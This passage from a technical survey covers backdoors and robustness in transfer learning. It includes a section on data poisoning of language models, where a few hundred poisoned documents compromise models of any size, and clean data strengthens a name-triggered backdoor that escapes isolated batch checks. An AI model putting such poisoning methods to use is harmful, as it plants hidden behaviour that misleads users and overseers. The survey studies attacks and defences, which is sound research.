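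The backdoor was also hard to remove or detect. The attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time after ten epochs of fine-tuning on a clean version of the support set, and 77.5% of the time after fine-tuning on a different clean set. Changes to brightness, contrast and colour lowered the success rate by at most about one percentage point. Neural Cleanse, a standard detector that searches for unusually small triggers, gave the model a score of 0.67, below the threshold of 2 for flagging a backdoor.

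All this assumes that the attacker knows the victim's backbone. When Liu and colleagues optimised the poisoned set on a different backbone, the success rate fell to about 20%, which is chance. Combining perturbations from several backbones raised it above 40%. Support poisoning depended on the backbone in the same way, so the need to know the backbone is probably the main practical limit on both attacks.

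### Backdoors planted during meta-training

An attacker may instead tamper with the shared parameters. In federated meta-learning, several users train one model by sending a server changes to its weights, without revealing their data. A dishonest user can train on mislabelled images that contain a trigger and send in the resulting weights. Each honest user later adapts the model to clean examples, but this may not erase the backdoor.

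Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, found that a single update from an attacker can plant a backdoor. They measured how often the model then assigned triggered images to the target class. On Omniglot the rate was 77% for images the attacker had not trained on, while accuracy on new classes stayed above 98%. On miniImageNet the rate was 55%, and accuracy on new classes fell from about 60% to 50%, a drop users might well notice.

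Another 50 rounds of honest meta-training on Omniglot lowered the rate only to 50%, and 100 rounds on miniImageNet lowered it to 48%. Most of the effect also remained after ten times the usual number of adaptation steps, even when the user's clean data included correctly labelled images of the classes that carried the trigger. However, the federation had only four users, and the attacker scaled up the poisoned update to outweigh the others. One update would probably have less effect in a large federation.

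Chen and colleagues proposed a defence that runs on the user's own machine. It mixes the received weights with random ones, keeping 30% of the received weights, and replaces the final layer with a matching network, which classifies a query by its similarity to the user's labelled examples. The user then fine-tunes the result on clean data. Attack success fell to about 20%, the chance level, within a few epochs. Accuracy on new classes stayed above 96% on Omniglot but dropped sharply on miniImageNet, to about 35%.

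Much of the benefit seems to come from the random weights. With the same mixture and an ordinary final layer, attack success on miniImageNet fell to 30%, and results on Omniglot were mostly similar to those with the matching network. When the user kept 60% of the received weights, the backdoor still worked on Omniglot even with the matching network. The defence therefore works partly by discarding what the model learned in meta-training, which would explain the loss of accuracy on the harder dataset.

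### When clean data does not dilute the poison

Evidence from language models suggests that a few bad examples can do harm in transfer learning even among thousands of clean ones. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to harmful fine-tuning data.

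*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack whose success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

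Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. The effect also occurs when no model learns from another's output. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, it labelled 60.5% of them as 7. When they instead added 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the figure fell to 6.2%.

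The proposed explanation is that the poisoned data leave the cause of the odd behaviour ambiguous. Every poisoned list contains both the number task and the name Michael, and fine-tuning attributes the German to the task, which is the more prominent feature. A chat question does not involve the number task, so no German appears. Clean lists show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model, the strength L of the backdoor is

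L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

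The experiments fit this pattern. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German, and removing the names from the prompts also eliminated the effect. The regression does not fully explain the backdoor, since a second model learned it from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

It is unclear whether these results apply to a support set of 25 images. The first model needed about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones to learn the backdoor, and apart from the digit classifier, the tests used two small language models. For larger fine-tuning sets, the result undermines the natural safety check of training on a suspect batch by itself and looking for bad behaviour, since the 5,000 number lists would have passed it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing names, templates and other marks of origin before combining data from different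 sources, but have not tested this.

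## Keeping or gaining robustness when fine-tuning a pre-trained model

A backbone trained on perturbed images keeps some of its robustness on a new task, as long as adaptation leaves its features mostly intact. Fine-tuning every weight on clean images can erase nearly all of that robustness. Adversarial fine-tuning can also make an ordinary backbone more robust, but so far it remains much less robust than one pre-trained adversarially. This gap matters in practice because adversarial pre-training takes a lot of compute, and nearly all the models people download were pre-trained without it.

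Most of the experiments below use full training sets, with ten to several thousand images per class, so they are evidence about transfer learning in general and only indirectly about five-shot tasks.

### Freezing a robust backbone

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) first investigated which part of a network makes it robust. They divided adversarially trained networks into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random values and retrained only those blocks on clean images. Retraining the final layers did not reduce robustness. Robustness dropped suddenly as they reset more blocks, so it seems to depend on the features and hardly at all on the head.

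They then froze a backbone trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted a new last layer to clean images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With a robust backbone, the model reached 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. With an ordinary backbone, it reached 83.05% and 0.00%. The robust backbone thus gave the model some robustness on the new task without any attacks in the second round of training, but clean accuracy was 11 points lower. The model was also far less robust than a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 from the start, which reached 45.84% robust accuracy.

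How much robustness carries over depends on how similar the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks are. A backbone trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes gave 25.16% robust accuracy on those classes and 15.86% on the other half.

The experiment closest to few-shot learning shrank the CIFAR-100 training set. With very few images per class, a frozen robust ImageNet backbone with a head fitted to clean images beat adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training during adaptation does little for a meta-learner with 25 images.

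A more complicated head does not make up for features that aren't robust. When Shafahi and colleagues added five layers on top of an ordinary ImageNet backbone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a PGD attack rose from 0.00% to 6.61%. They suspected gradient masking, so they switched to an attack whose loss does not flatten out when the model is confident, and accuracy fell back to 0.00%. Models built on a robust backbone stayed robust under the same attack.

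### A bound on the loss under attack

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved how far the features limit the damage when the head is linear. Let g be the frozen backbone, W the weights of the head, and L and L_adv the expected loss on clean and attacked inputs. For n randomly drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

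L_adv − L ≤ ‖W‖ · C₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂ + C₂ √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

C₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the class scores change, and C₂ is the largest value the loss can take. For the usual cross-entropy loss, C₁ is 2 and ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W. The average in the middle is the adversarial sensitivity score, which measures how far an attacker can move the features of a typical image. The last term covers the error from using a finite sample and shrinks as n grows.

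The bound is too loose to be much use as a numerical estimate. For a robust CIFAR-100 backbone applied to CIFAR-10, the main term is 4.4 × 2 × 0.98, or about 8.6, while the loss rose by only 0.74 under attack. Uniform guessing among ten classes gives a loss of just 2.3, so a bound of 8.6 on the increase doesn't rule out complete failure.

The sensitivity score is more useful as a warning, because it needs neither labels nor a trained head. Nern and colleagues measured it for a robust ImageNet backbone, which scored 1.27 on ImageNet itself, and then fitted linear heads for three other datasets:

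| New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photographs of scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

The backbone is stable on photographs like those it was trained on but fragile on small images enlarged to the same size, and this fragility does not show up in clean accuracy. Three datasets is a small sample, but someone with unlabelled medical scans could run the same check before relying on a backbone described as robust.

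### Fine-tuning without forgetting

The bound applies to a fixed backbone. Fine-tuning changes g, and the sensitivity score with it.

One way to limit the change is to penalise it. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on clean images with the loss

L(x, y) + λ ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖₂

where z₀ gives the features of the original robust backbone and z those of the model in training. Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with almost no penalty gave 89.07% clean accuracy and 0.61% robust accuracy. With λ = 0.005, the figures were 79.35% and 17.61%. That is about the same robust accuracy as the frozen backbone had, with 7 points more clean accuracy.

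Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared ways of adapting larger models. One was Swin, a vision transformer that compares patches within small windows, adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet at 4/255. These are its results on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, under 10-step PGD at 8/255:

| What the training changes | Training images | Clean | Robust |
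|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | Clean | 87.89% | 0.16% |
| Head only | Clean | 85.01% | 47.10% |
| All weights | Perturbed | 77.35% | 49.13% |
| Head only | Perturbed | 81.79% | 54.47% |
| Head first, then all weights | Perturbed | 83.78% | 55.42% |

Fine-tuning all weights on clean images destroyed the backbone's robustness and raised clean accuracy by less than 3 points. Even when the training images were perturbed, fine-tuning only the head gave higher clean accuracy and robustness than fine-tuning the full network.

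Training only the head does not always give more robustness than training all weights. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, training the head alone gave 37.30% robust accuracy, while training all weights gave 59.12%. Nern and colleagues found that the better choice also depended on the backbone in ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. With an ImageNet backbone, robust accuracy was 38.4% after changing all weights and 15.8% after changing only the head. With a CIFAR-100 backbone, it was 3.9% after changing all weights and 42.2% after changing only the head. Frozen features preserve robustness only if they were already stable on the new images.

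Hua and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only a linear head on frozen features, in 51 models across five datasets. The head-only method's relative performance in ordinary training correlated strongly (0.896) with its relative robustness in adversarial training. Comparing the two methods on clean images is therefore a quick test. If the head-only method nearly matches full fine-tuning there, it will probably do well under attack too.

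The last row of the table shows their own method, robust linear initialization. It trains the head on perturbed images with the backbone frozen, then continues adversarial training on all weights at a lower learning rate. The reasoning resembles that of Kumar and colleagues, who trained the head first so that later updates would distort the features less. Averaged over five datasets, adversarial fine-tuning from a random head reached 76.28% clean accuracy and 40.04% robust accuracy, while robust linear initialization reached 84.01% and 46.25%.

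About two thirds of the gain in robust accuracy comes from Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds, where robust accuracy rose from 24.79% to 45.57%. The average gain on the other four datasets was 2.6 points. On Stanford Dogs, the head alone had already reached 45.45%, with the same clean accuracy of 91.55%, so the second stage added almost nothing. The dataset's photographs also come from ImageNet, on which the backbone was pre-trained.

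There are other reasons for caution. On CUB, the bird dataset, the robust head lowered robust accuracy for three of the four fine-tuning methods that Hua and colleagues combined it with. On Caltech256, a head trained on clean images, without attacks in the first stage, gave more than half of the improvement, reaching 52.85%. The 10-step PGD test was also lenient, since AutoAttack at the same budget cut the Stanford Dogs score from 45.57% to 30.90%.

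### Whether robust backbones improve clean accuracy

A robust backbone may be useful even if nobody attacks the model. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared clean accuracy on 12 datasets after transfer from robust and ordinary ImageNet models. The robust models were less accurate on ImageNet, which normally predicts worse transfer.

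With frozen features, they nevertheless scored higher on all 12 datasets. The gains were large on CIFAR-10 (95.50% against 81.29%) and CIFAR-100 (81.16% against 60.08%), about 6 points on aircraft and 7 on cars, and negligible on textures, flowers and pets. After full fine-tuning, most of the advantage disappeared. The largest remaining gain was 3 points on CIFAR-100, and results on four datasets were nearly tied.

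The CIFAR-10 result conflicts with one from the year before. Shafahi and colleagues froze ImageNet backbones and found the ordinary one more accurate than the robust one, at 90.49% against 88.33%. Both groups enlarged the images and trained only a linear head, but Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary backbone scored 9 points higher than the best ordinary one in the later study. Part of the later study's 14-point gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline. Differences in the pre-training attack could also matter.

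Salman and colleagues also chose the best pre-training budget separately for each dataset, measuring the budget as the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image. The best value was 3.0 for CIFAR-10, 1.0 for CIFAR-100 and roughly a tenth of that for the rest. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a length of 3 moves each value by about 2/255. They used fresh random seeds for the final scores, so those scores did not simply reflect lucky runs during selection. Someone with five labelled photographs per class could hardly make the same choice reliably.

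They explain the different optima by how fine the details that distinguish the classes are. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image turns each pixel into a block of pixels, so the differences between classes are coarse, and features that are insensitive to small changes still capture them. Telling aircraft variants apart may depend on details that a very robust backbone has learned to ignore. When they shrank the other datasets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with the pre-training budget in much the same way across datasets, as this explanation predicts.

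Higher clean accuracy after transfer does not mean that the model is still robust. The Caltech256 results above show how completely a robust backbone can lose its robustness during ordinary fine-tuning.

### Making an ordinary backbone robust

Early results led several groups to conclude that robust pre-training was indispensable. Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a Swin transformer without robust pre-training on Caltech256 and got 62.71% clean and 34.77% robust accuracy, both about 14 points lower than with a robustly pre-trained Swin. Methods that train only a small part of the network never passed 20% robust accuracy on that dataset. More pre-training data did not help either. A CLIP vision transformer reached only 5.29% robust accuracy, compared with 25.91% for the same architecture pre-trained on ImageNet.

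*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on perturbed images can delay learning of the new task. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model starts to learn the task in the first epoch. With images perturbed at 4/255, validation accuracy passed 5% only around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models, and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, which has 100 similar aircraft variants. Training lasted 50 epochs, so the aircraft model had little time left to learn. Longer delays went with larger losses in final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.

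Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, lets the model learn the task first. At epoch t, training uses the budget ε(t) = α(t) · ε_goal, with

α(t) = 0 for t < T₁

α(t) = (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂

α(t) = 1 for t ≥ T₂

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. The first 12 epochs are ordinary fine-tuning, the budget rises linearly over the next 25, and the rest use the full budget. They based both values on measurements of the worst case, Swin on aircraft, and kept them for every other combination of model and dataset.

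The study covered six ordinary backbones and five datasets. These are some of the results at 4/255, under a ten-step version of Auto-PGD. The "Expected" measure is explained below.

| Backbone and dataset | Fixed budget: clean | Robust | Expected | Schedule: clean | Robust | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Aircraft | 6.40% | 2.80% | 4.48% | 58.60% | 13.20% | 34.95% |
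| Vision transformer, Dogs | 56.40% | 19.97% | 36.93% | 70.69% | 15.69% | 41.62% |
| Swin, Cars | 60.20% | 29.70% | 44.74% | 84.70% | 43.20% | 66.41% |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 79.97% | 57.16% | 69.19% | 85.43% | 56.39% | 72.04% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 67.47% | 40.02% | 53.74% | 76.55% | 34.74% | 55.67% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.80% | 1.60% | 2.23% | 90.90% | 74.10% | 84.33% |

When fixed-budget training failed, training with the schedule succeeded, with the largest improvement for the convolutional CLIP model on cars. In the other cases, the schedule mainly raised clean accuracy and sometimes lowered robustness. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule in 9 of the 30 combinations, including all four non-CLIP backbones on dogs. At 8/255, where fixed-budget training failed more often, it gave higher robust accuracy in only 3.

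The scores fell only slightly under AutoAttack in the cases tested. Swin's robust accuracy at 4/255 dropped from 32.00% to 31.40% on aircraft and from 43.20% to 42.00% on cars.

Varying the schedule for Swin on cars at 4/255 shows which part of it matters:

| Last clean epoch (T₁) | Full budget from (T₂) | Clean | Robust | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.20% | 31.90% | 45.89% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90% | 1.40% | 1.74% |
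| 0 | 50 | 82.30% | 40.30% | 63.95% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10% | 48.60% | 66.64% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.70% | 43.20% | 66.41% |

Learning the task first is not enough, because accuracy collapsed and never recovered when the perturbation budget jumped from zero to its full value at epoch 12. Raising the budget slowly from the start, with no clean phase, gave most of the benefit. The gradual increase therefore seems to be essential, which would mean that the delay in learning does not fully explain the original failure.

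(The first row repeats a combination from the previous table, but with 31.90% robust accuracy instead of 29.70%. At 8/255 the two versions of this baseline differ more, with 13.20% and 6.50% clean accuracy, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.)

Ngnawé and colleagues also ran fixed-budget training on backbones that were already robust. On aircraft at 4/255, the robust Swin reached 74.00% clean and 56.50% robust accuracy, while the ordinary Swin trained with the schedule reached 73.80% and 32.00%. The robust ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, reached 78.30% and 62.00%, against 78.40% and 38.00% for the ordinary one with the schedule. The schedule closed the gap in clean accuracy but left a gap of about 24 points in robust accuracy. Applying it to the robust backbones mostly lowered their robustness, with Swin falling from 56.50% to 49.90%, so the schedule helps ordinary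 backbones but is a doubtful choice for robust ones.

Nobody has shown that the schedule works with a handful of images. The datasets are small for deep learning, but Caltech256 provides 57 training photographs per class. An automatic version, which starts raising the budget once validation accuracy levels off, performed nearly as well but needs labelled images for validation.

### What expected robustness can hide

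Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

(1/ε_goal) ∫₀^ε_goal Acc(ε) dε

Ngnawé and colleagues introduced this metric because clean accuracy applies only when no input is attacked, and robust accuracy only when every input is attacked at full strength. They estimate the integral from accuracies measured at attack strengths 1/255 apart. For a target strength of 4/255, clean accuracy and accuracy at 4/255 each have a weight of 1/8, and accuracies at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 each have a weight of 1/4.

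By this measure, the schedule gave better results in all 60 comparisons across the two target budgets. In one of them, the vision transformer on dogs, expected robustness rose from 36.93% to 41.62% while robust accuracy fell from 19.97% to 15.69%. The model trained with the schedule makes fewer errors if perturbations of all sizes are equally frequent. But an attacker who can use 4/255 has no reason to use less, and the model does worse against that attacker.

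The average can also hide a trade-off that a user would care about. In the table of schedules, the last two rows have almost the same expected robustness, but the second-to-last row has 5.4 points more robust accuracy and 3.6 points less clean accuracy than the last row.

The estimate is above zero even for a model with no robustness. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy at every budget from 1/255 upwards would score 90/8, or 11.25%. That is higher than the 4.48% of the vision transformer that failed to learn aircraft with a fixed budget. Expected robustness is a reasonable summary when it is reported alongside clean and robust accuracy, as it is in the original tables.

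Oddly, training directly for expected robustness works less well than the schedule. When the researchers drew the perturbation strength for training at random between zero and the target, Swin's expected robustness on aircraft was 18.57%, compared with 53.75% for the schedule. Random draws include strong perturbations in the first epochs, when they do the most harm.

### Cheaper adversarial fine-tuning

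Computing the attacks takes up most of the time in adversarial fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed the fine-tuning of a Swin model on Caltech256. Fine-tuning all weights took 2.26 hours on clean images and 13.50 hours with seven-step PGD. Training only the head took 0.71 hours on clean images but still took 11.98 hours with PGD.

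Training with one-step FGSM attacks is an obvious way to reduce computation, but it is risky when training from scratch. The model can suddenly learn to resist only one-step perturbations and lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi found that this did not happen in fine-tuning at 4/255 or 8/255. Averaged over five datasets and four ways of adapting a Swin, robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower with FGSM than with multi-step training at 4/255, and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. FGSM also slightly raised clean accuracy and took a quarter of the time. On the two datasets tested with AutoAttack, the average gaps were half a point or less. One of those datasets was Oxford Flowers, whose standard training set has only ten photographs per class.

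When all weights were trainable, overfitting began at a perturbation size of 12/255 and reduced robust accuracy by 10 points at 16/255. When only the head was trainable, overfitting did not appear even at 32/255, probably because a linear layer on fixed features has little capacity to learn such a shortcut.

The backbones in these experiments were already robust, so it is unclear whether one-step attacks are equally safe for an ordinary backbone, which has to gain all its robustness during fine-tuning. The scores are also the best reached at any point in training, so they would not show a late collapse, though the researchers report that training stayed stable at the standard budgets.

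FGSM also speeds up robust linear initialization. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, using one-step FGSM instead of seven-step PGD in both stages cut the time from 12.5 hours to 3 and lowered robust accuracy from 36.56% to 35.34%. Hua and colleagues had reported 45.57% for nominally the same PGD method, backbone and test, so training details evidently matter far more here than the choice between one step and seven.

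Another line of work saves memory by training fewer weights. LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen network, tends to lose robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) instead updates less than 5% of the original weights. It runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients on perturbed images, then trains only those.

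They chose this design because the gradients are very uneven. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Setting those weights to zero in a robust model cut its PGD accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Picking weights by their gradients on clean images gave 25.36% robust accuracy after training instead of 44.41%.

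These are the results under AutoAttack at 8/255, all starting from ordinary ImageNet backbones. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs.

| Backbone and dataset | All weights: clean | Robust | LoRA: clean | Robust | Sparse: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.04% | 41.16% | 79.51% | 38.63% | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 72.00% | 35.92% | 67.29% | 29.85% | 67.37% | 33.20% |
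| Vision transformer, TinyImageNet | 58.82% | 14.92% | 55.53% | 4.89% | 54.40% | 14.34% |

Sparse updates kept most of the robustness of full training and clearly beat LoRA, especially on TinyImageNet. They lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points compared with full training. They saved no time, because the program still computes every gradient before discarding most of them. Peak memory fell only from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB.

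The choice of weights also depended on when it was made. When Wang and colleagues repeated the selection at epoch 10, only 56% of the original choices remained. The method trained 3.1 million weights, or 3.6% of the total in this vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. A natural next experiment would be to combine sparse updates with a rising budget on ordinary backbones.

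### Attacks built from the public backbone alone

All the robust scores above come from attacks on the finished classifier. An attacker may know less than that, for example only that a company built its classifier on a particular public model. The attacker can download the same backbone and look for the permitted change that moves an image's features furthest:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂

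This is the quantity inside the sensitivity score, so the attacker needs neither labels nor the head. The same kind of attack defeated DINOv2 in the tests described earlier.

A large shift in features does not guarantee an error. If the classifier uses a linear head on the unchanged backbone, the prediction y survives whenever

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

as Nern and colleagues proved. Here f_y is the score of the predicted class and W_y its row of weights. Suppose "ferret" scores 3 points above "meerkat" and their rows of weights differ by a vector of length 2. The features must then move by at least 1.5 to change the answer to meerkat, and only a shift in exactly the right direction succeeds at that distance. An attacker who does not know W cannot aim for that direction, and so will usually need a larger shift.

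With the robust ImageNet backbone, 56.2% of the Intel Image test pictures met this condition, but only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures did. The researchers used an attack to estimate the largest shift, and a better attack might move the features further, so even the pictures that passed have no strict guarantee.

Attacking the backbone alone can never do more damage than the best attack on the whole classifier. To the extent that the robust accuracies in this section were measured with strong enough attacks, they already account for backbone-only attacks. This offers little reassurance about an ordinary backbone with a new head, because its robust accuracy is already close to zero.

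Fine-tuning all weights makes the deployed model differ from the public copy, which might weaken the attack. In the tests described earlier, poisoned support images were less effective on a different backbone, but perturbed queries transferred well between separately trained networks. A fine-tuned model is usually more similar to its starting point than two such networks are to each other. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret is therefore weak protection unless the training also made the features more stable.

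## Few-shot adaptation of vision-language models under attack

CLIP, a model that matches images to text, can classify photographs of a new class from the class name alone, and a few labelled photographs can improve the result without any change to the model's weights. Training on perturbed copies of those photographs adds some robustness, mainly when the image encoder is already robust. Defences applied at test time have much higher published scores, but most of that advantage disappeared in the few tests where the attack was designed to account for the defence.

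### Classes described in words

CLIP has two encoders, which learned from about 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar features. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a ferret". The text encoder turns the description of class k into a vector wₖ, and the image encoder turns the photograph x into a vector z(x). With both scaled to length 1, the probability of class k is

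p(class k | x) = exp(z(x)·wₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z(x)·wⱼ / τ)

where the temperature τ sets how strongly the model favours the best match. The rule resembles ProtoNet's, with a description in place of the average of five support photographs. An attacker who perturbs the photograph moves z(x), while the class vectors stay where they are.

Prompt tuning uses labelled photographs to improve the descriptions. It replaces the words "a photo of a" before the class name with a few vectors v, which gradient descent adjusts while both encoders stay fixed. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the adversarial version, which is ordinary adversarial training that updates only v.

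A text prompt can only move the class vectors, so it cannot reduce how far an attack shifts the image's features. With an ordinary image encoder, it has the same weakness as a robust head on a fragile backbone. Researchers therefore start from a robust encoder or add learned vectors to the image encoder as well.

### Robust image encoders

TeCoA (2022) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on perturbed images from one dataset so that their features match the description of the correct class. FARE (2024) needs no labels, because it trains the encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same features that the original CLIP gives the clean one. The resulting encoder can serve other tasks without further training.

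Some of the robustness carries over to other datasets. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) compares the encoders on 12 datasets, ranging from pets to satellite images, with 10-step PGD at 1/255 as the attack. Ordinary CLIP had 66.52% clean accuracy and 3.40% robust accuracy, TeCoA had 43.15% and 26.40%, and FARE had 54.41% and 22.83%. FARE probably loses less clean accuracy than TeCoA because its training keeps the features close to those of the original CLIP.

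Later work changes the training recipe. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that perturbations computed against CLIP's usual similarity score may fail against richer descriptions of the class, which makes them poor training material. Using richer descriptions in training improved robustness across 16 datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports better transfer and clean accuracy from fine-tuning that stays closer to CLIP's original training. (Adversarially fine-tuning a whole CLIP model for a single task is also possible, but it can fail unless the perturbation budget rises gradually.)

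### Tuning prompts on perturbed images

Adversarial prompt tuning is cheaper because it leaves the encoders alone. The main methods differ in how they connect the image and text prompts. AdvVLP learns the two separately, AdvMaPLe computes the image prompts from the text prompts, and FAP computes the text prompts from the image prompts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, compared them on 11 datasets with 16 examples per class, under 100-step PGD at 1/255:

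| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| AdvVP (image prompts only) | 33.59% | 14.28% |
| AdvVLP | 58.62% | 30.84% |
| AdvMaPLe | 64.24% | 32.98% |
| FAP | 65.32% | 34.61% |

AdvMaPLe's lead over AdvVLP in average robust accuracy comes entirely from two datasets, satellite pictures and food. The two methods are nearly tied on the other nine, so connecting the prompts makes little difference on most datasets. AdvVP's average is low partly because training failed on food and human actions, with about 1% clean accuracy on each.

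The starting encoder makes a bigger difference. In a related test, both groups tuned FAP on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 examples per class, and attacked it at 1/255. Liu and colleagues started from ordinary CLIP and measured 38.05% robust accuracy on those classes, while Chen and colleagues started from a TeCoA encoder and measured 57.27%.

### ADAPT and its decoy prompts

Chen and colleagues found that adversarial prompt tuning can harm robustness on classes outside the training set. When they tuned prompts on half of the classes in Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the loss on perturbed images stayed stable for those classes but rose steadily for the other half. They attribute this to shortcuts, features that identify perturbed images of the training classes but don't help with other classes.

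They illustrate the problem with images with only two features. One training class is centred on (1.5, 3) and the other on (−1.5, −3). The second feature separates the classes more widely, so training gives it more weight. If the model learns the weights (1, 2), a typical example of the first class, which should have a positive score, scores 1.5 + 6 = 7.5. In the new data the second feature is reversed, so the first class is centred on (1.5, −3) and scores 1.5 − 6 = −4.5, which is wrong. The weights (1, 0) would give 1.5 in both cases.

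ADAPT, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, trains decoy prompts to pick up shortcuts and a target prompt to avoid them. Each training step has three parts:

1. PGD perturbs the training images against the target prompt.
2. A decoy prompt, drawn at random from a small pool, learns to classify these images, with a penalty for resembling the hand-written description.
3. The target prompt learns to classify the same images by minimising

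L(x + δ, w_t, y) + β ‖w_t − w_h‖₁ + λ cos²(w̄_t, w̄_d)

Here w_t, w_h and w_d are the class vectors from the target, hand-written and decoy prompts, and a bar marks an average over classes. The β term keeps the target prompt close to the hand-written one. The λ term pushes the target's average class vector towards being perpendicular to the decoy's. Only the target prompt remains after training, so classification takes no longer than with an ordinary learned prompt.

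The combined score H is the harmonic mean of clean accuracy A and robust accuracy R:

H = 2AR / (A + R)

It stays close to the lower of the two, and a model with 90% clean and 0% robust accuracy scores zero. These are the averages over 11 datasets at 4/255, all starting from a TeCoA encoder, which scored 16.34% with hand-written prompts:

| Method | H, 1-shot | H, 4-shot | H, 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
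| Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning (text) | 17.40% | 21.91% | 29.02% |
| FAP (text and image) | 19.55% | 22.77% | 28.39% |
| ADAPT (text) | 19.04% | 23.37% | 29.53% |
| ADAPT (text and image) | 19.96% | 24.78% | 30.11% |

The rise from 19.96% to 30.11% comes mostly from having more examples, since ordinary prompt tuning improves even more and finishes about a point behind. Robust accuracy is also low. The 1-shot score combines 38.06% clean accuracy with 13.53% robust accuracy, and robust accuracy is about 21% at 16 shots.

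ADAPT helps more with classes it was not tuned on. Here the models trained on 16 examples from each of half the classes, again at 4/255:

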